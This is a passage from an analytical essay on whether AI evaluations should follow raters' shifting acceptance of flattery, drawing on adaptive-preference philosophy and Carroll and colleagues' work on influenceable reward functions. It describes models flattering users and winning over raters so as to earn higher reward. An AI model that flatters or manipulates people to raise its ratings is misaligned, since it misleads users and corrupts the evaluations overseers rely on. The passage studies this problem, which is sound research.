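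No figures on changes in perceived warmth appear to be public yet. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference abstract by Ehrhardt, describes plans to test whether people who come to find an AI creepier later trust it less, but gives no results. Faller and colleagues list several of the analyses as still in progress.

In the questionnaire for the last survey, IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, participants name their favourite AI system and rate, from 1 to 7, statements such as "There is a feeling of human warmth in the interaction" and "I have fun using" it. They also say how close they feel to it and whether it makes them uneasy. These questions measure how warm an AI seems and how much people like it, not whether they think its manner is acceptable. One question asks what role AI systems "SHOULD" take, with answers such as servant, teacher and friend, but it goes to people who don't currently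 use AI.

Participants' favourite systems include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Siri and Alexa, which makes a useful comparison possible. Suppose the average warmth rating rose from 4.0 in March 2025 to 4.4 in May among people who chose ChatGPT, and from 3.8 to 3.9 among everyone else. The difference between the two changes is

(4.4 − 4.0) − (3.9 − 3.8) = 0.3

Those 0.3 points would probably reflect something particular to ChatGPT, such as the warmer version that OpenAI had released in late March. But if publicity had changed what people think any AI should do, answers about acceptable behaviour should have moved in both groups, including among people who had never used the flattering update. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for. They would have to look at the change the groups shared, but any other event that spring might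 also have caused it.

Only 434 of the panel's original 1,007 participants took part in the last survey, so drop-out could distort that survey's averages. The study also excluded people who neither used AI nor were open to using it soon. They might hold the strictest views of how a machine should talk, and a change in norms across the whole population would have to include them.

Researchers can't go back and survey people before April 2025, but they could reuse judgements from that time. PRISM, the collection of scored replies that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, predates the incident. Researchers could satisfy the second premise by showing the same people some of its warmest and most flattering replies again, under the original instructions. Including some of PRISM's plain replies would help to separate a change in views of flattery from the general rise in expectations that Chatbot Arena's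 voters showed. A new question about whether a model ought to answer this way would give later surveys a baseline, but it would come too late to measure any change since 2025.

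## Whether evaluations should follow a standard that moves

Suppose an evaluator has shown, using anchor items, that people accept more flattery than they did six months ago. The evaluator still has to choose whether to grade new models by the old standard or the new one. More ratings can't settle that choice, because it depends on whose judgement ought to count.

Suppose that in January a rater called Ruth sees the reply to the would-be café owner that begins, "You have a rare instinct for business", and rejects it as flattery. She then uses a flattering model until July, when she sees the same reply again and accepts it.

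### The case for following current judgements

The argument for using Ruth's July verdict is that a model should suit its users, and that their current standard is the best evidence of what suits them. If so, new ratings should replace old ones.

One objection to a moving standard is that a model should do more than suit its users. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that crowd preference doesn't solve the problems of alignment. It proposes a non-negotiable floor of widely accepted goals, with cultural adaptation allowed only where it doesn't compromise them. Someone who defends using current judgements can accept this floor and reply that it leaves most questions of manner open, since no widely accepted goal determines how cheerful a greeting should be. Flattery is harder to classify, because whether the café owner has a rare instinct for business is a question of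 fact, and the answer doesn't change when Ruth stops minding the compliment.

A different objection to the claim that present standards are the best evidence comes from the philosophy of adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. He argues that if desires adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the right policy is the one that satisfies people's desires. Likewise, if users could get used to any manner, every model would eventually pass, and current ratings would give developers no guidance.

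Ruth resembles the fox only if she wanted a plainer model and couldn't get one. That is possible, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested flattered users on average. She might not know that this had happened. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought people adapt in this way unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something they can't have.

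In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples, far graver than flattery, is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. She eventually left and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum notes that Vasanti had not previously thought of the abuse as a violation of her rights.

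Vasanti's earlier judgement was the adapted one, so her case doesn't support always preferring old ratings. It also shows that people can put up with something without preferring it. An evaluator could check for this by showing Ruth the flattering reply beside a plain one. If she calls the flattering reply acceptable but still picks the plain one, she may have stopped expecting anything better.

The best reply to the objection is that adapting is often sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who can't afford a garden and comes to love city parks hasn't made a mistake. So the fact that Ruth adapted doesn't discredit her July verdict unless an evaluator has a reason to distrust the way she adapted.

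### The case for holding a standard fixed

People who want a fixed standard usually argue that it keeps scores comparable over time. If raters became more lenient between January and July, a new version of a model could outscore an old one without being any better.

This shows that both versions need the same standard, but not that it has to be January's. The evaluator could save the old replies and have July's raters grade both sets. Advocates of a fixed standard can reply that every past score would then change whenever tastes did, so nobody could set a target in January and check in July whether a developer had met it. That is inconvenient, but it isn't a reason to think January's raters were right.

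The stronger argument is that if a model changes its users' tastes, it should not be graded by those new tastes. Otherwise a company could raise its model's score without improving the model, by having it flatter people until they stopped objecting.

An obvious objection is that this is condescending to Ruth. She is an adult, and the evaluator would ignore the view she now holds, July's, in favour of one she has given up. The reply is that Ruth can still use whatever model she likes, since the evaluator only declines to count her approval as evidence that the model is good.

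It is also hard to tell which tastes a model produced, and some of the changes that models cause are welcome. People use tutoring and therapy chatbots partly to change. If evaluations excluded every taste that a model had influenced, these chatbots would get no credit for changes their users wanted.

### Eight ways to grade a model that changes people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything an AI does. They let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and which the AI's own actions can alter. The total score over a period is then

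sum over each step t of R(θ, what the AI did at step t)

and someone has to choose which θ to put in the formula.

One of their examples concerns Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and its numbers can also be applied to Ruth. Suppose that in January she scores a month with a plain model at 10 and a month with a flattering one at −100. After one flattering month she is used to praise, and scores another flattering month at 100 and a plain one at −100. If she scores each month by the standard she held at its start, six months of flattery total −100 + 5 × 100 = 400, while six plain months total 60. The flattering months would total 600 if she scored them all by her July standard, and −600 by her January one.

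Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, which give these results for Ruth:

| Option | Whose standard counts | Better model for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each month's Ruth, for that month | Flattering | Rewards changing people into those who are easier to please |
| Final reward | July's Ruth, for every month | Flattering | Ignores everyone she was before |
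| Initial reward | January's Ruth, for every month | Plain | Locks in her first view, even if it was wrong |
| Natural shifts | Ruth as she would have become without the AI | Plain | Gives up on improvements that only the AI could bring |
| Constrained real-time | Each month's Ruth, but the AI may not alter how her views develop | Plain | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The current Ruth, for the next month only | Plain at first, but flattering once she is used to it | Misses harm that appears later |
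| Privileged reward | Whichever Ruth the evaluator considers right | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ruth, each with a veto | Plain | May permit nothing at all |

The last option, ParetoUD, picks from behaviours that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that they score at least as highly as the AI doing nothing under every state of mind the person could reach. It rejects any of these that another beats under one state of mind without being worse under the rest. Doing nothing always qualifies, and in Bob's case it is the only behaviour that does. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot, which has to answer in some tone.

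Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are toy cases with invented numbers, and the researchers assume that everyone's reward functions are known. But toy cases are enough to show that an option can fail, and real evaluators would know less about these functions.

Evaluations can go wrong whether they follow people's changing preferences or hold to their original ones. Repeatedly retraining on fresh ratings might not free Ruth from a flattering model, because once she likes flattery she will keep asking for it. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even as he scored every day of it at −10.

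The researchers also consider which options resemble current training. Real-time reward resembles a recommender system that learns from clicks. Standard RLHF can be read as final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them, so a model can earn more reward by winning them over with flattery. It can also be read as myopic, because training usually looks only at the next reply. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, but under either reading of RLHF, training does not protect the view Ruth held in January once a model has changed it.

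Their most useful example for evaluators is Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it nudges her, she has more energy and is glad it did. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet most people would be far more comfortable with the trainer than with the conspiracy theories. No formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently, so an evaluator has to know what caused the change.

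### One changed verdict, four causes

Boredom is no reason to give Ruth's July answer more weight. If she is bored with rating and now accepts whatever is in front of her, the July answer should count for less than the January one. If she has grown used to the compliment itself (habituation), her answer is a fair report of how it strikes someone used to it, but a poor guide to how it will strike a newcomer. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that when a person turns down breakfast just after eating it, it is debatable whether what they want from the AI has really changed.

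Better information is the clearest reason to prefer Ruth's July verdict. Suppose she first rejected the reply because she assumed that people who are praised ignore the warning that follows, and in spring she reads good evidence that they don't. She still wants the café owner to heed the warning, and she now knows more about what would prevent that. But if the flattering model instead persuaded her with a false claim, her July verdict rests on an error. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should not be allowed to increase the factual errors behind people's preferences.

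Now suppose Ruth has come to depend on the model. She turns to it for praise on bad days, and rejecting the café reply would mean criticising something she needs. Her January verdict is then a better guide to what a model should do. Strong demand in July wouldn't change that, since people's wish for AI companionship can grow with exposure. Her July feelings still matter for how a company treats her, because taking the praise away overnight could hurt her, even if she would have been better off without it.

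Public debate is a more mixed case. Suppose Ruth spends the spring hearing from people whom flattery harmed and people whom it encouraged, and decides that adults can cope with a compliment. Acceptance is a judgement about what a model ought to do, including to other people, and hearing from those people is a good way to improve that judgement. Her July judgement should then count for more than her earlier one. But people also pick up opinions because they are fashionable, and Ruth may have got most of her arguments from the model. An evaluator would want to know whether she can give reasons for her new view and where she found them.

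Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the kidney judgements. Developers might reasonably ignore a change in people's answers if it happened because they had begun to skip some of the details, but should follow it if the later answers were better thought out. Reweighting the data is a suitable technical remedy for legitimate changes, while random changes call for training methods that tolerate noise.

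Ruth's actual change could have all four causes at once, and a bare "acceptable" doesn't reveal how much each contributed.

### Changes that people would endorse

A middle position is to follow a change only if people endorse it once they know what caused it. This seems to sort Ruth's cases correctly, since she would presumably stand by a view she reached through evidence or debate, and might reject one she traced to boredom or dependence.

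But the change can also alter what Ruth endorses. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when he later learns about the methods, he is glad the government used them. His approval isn't a good test of whether the influence was acceptable, even though he knows how it was done. Similarly, if Ruth became dependent on the model, she might read a full account of how it won her over and feel only gratitude.

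Asking Ruth what kind of person she wants to be may not help. Pettigrew points out that such second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, so she may now prefer to be someone who enjoys praise. It also matters when she is asked. An addict's craving can pass a test that only requires people to endorse a preference while they have it. Requiring endorsement beforehand would rule out many good changes, such as a reluctant parent coming to love their child.

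Asking both before and after looks safer, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this can fail too. He compares two people who are deciding whether to adopt, and puts numbers on how much they value each life:

| | Before adopting: child-free, parent | After adopting: child-free, parent | Weighted total: child-free, parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12, 8 | 4, 128 | 12, 38 |
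| Unhappy parent | 120, 128 | 8, 12 | 120, 99 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes a test based on those preferences. But they value their life as a parent at only 12, when they could have had a life they valued at 120. Ruth might likewise prefer the flattering model in both January and July, even if she gets much less out of every conversation by July. Asking Ruth which model she prefers would not reveal that loss.

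To fix this, Pettigrew has each self decide on behalf of all the person's selves, using a weighted average of their values. The last column gives the earlier self three-quarters of the weight. For the happy parent, parenthood comes to ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free totals don't change, because someone who stays child-free keeps the same values. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted totals favour it both before and after. This rules out nudging the unhappy parent, as he intends.

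However, it allows the government to nudge the happy parent, although Pettigrew introduced that case as one where a nudge seems illegitimate. The weights hardly matter, because the later self values parenthood at 128, so giving that self more than one-thirtieth of the weight is enough to favour adoption beforehand. This is a serious flaw for an evaluator of AI personality, because the more strongly a model attaches people to itself, the more their later approval counts. With the earlier numbers for Ruth, January's calculation favours flattery if July's Ruth gets more than 55% of the weight. If July's Ruth were twice as enthusiastic, 37% would be enough.

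Pettigrew argues that every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that selves that a decision affects heavily may deserve more. But he also allows people to give less weight to future selves they don't recognise as themselves. He accepts that many people have never settled on any weights, so an evaluator would often have to supply them.

Kanwal and Tran would judge the whole period by a person's final preferences, but also cap how far and how fast an AI may move those preferences compared with a baseline. For flattery, an evaluator might allow acceptance to rise no more than five points above its level among users of the baseline model. The cap would flag a change that dependent users endorse, but it would also flag a good change that happened quickly. The researchers leave open the size of the cap and the choice of baseline. Ruth's baseline could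 be a plain model, no model or a tactful friend, and she might have turned out differently with each.

Asking whether people endorse a change in their standards is more useful for rejecting changes than for approving them. A user who depends on the model has reason to defend it, so if Ruth learns what caused her change and disowns it, that is strong evidence against following it. Her approval would be much weaker evidence in favour. Some of Cheng, Lam and colleagues' participants did have second thoughts when they saw how often they asked AI for personal judgements.

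### What each position means for testing

A fixed test set consists of saved replies and people's verdicts on them. All three positions allow the replies to be kept but differ on what to do with the verdicts.

| Position | Old verdicts on the fixed set | Fresh ratings | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current judgements | Replace them each period, and regrade every version | Decide the grade | Rewarding a model for wearing down objections |
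| Hold the standard fixed | Keep them | Reveal drift and cover new kinds of reply | Preserving an early error |
| Follow endorsed changes | Keep them until the cause of a change is clear | Come with reasons and a record of what raters have used | Trusting the approval of people who depend on the model |

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns people to use a flattering or a plain model for six months, and both groups judge Ruth's café reply in January and July. Acceptance rises from 30% to 50% in the flattering group and from 30% to 38% in the plain group. The eight-point rise that the groups share can't have come from using a flattering model, and probably reflects public debate, new information or practice at rating. The flattering model caused the other 12 points, though some of that effect may be useful learning rather than dependence.

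An evaluator who follows current judgements would ask raters like these for their verdicts and record 50%. An evaluator who holds the standard fixed would keep 30% and treat the rise as a finding about people. An evaluator who follows endorsed changes would move to 38% if raters in the plain group could give good reasons for their new view. This evaluator would add any of the remaining 12 points only if there were evidence that people had learned something from the flattering model, and would not count their saying they were happy with it as enough.
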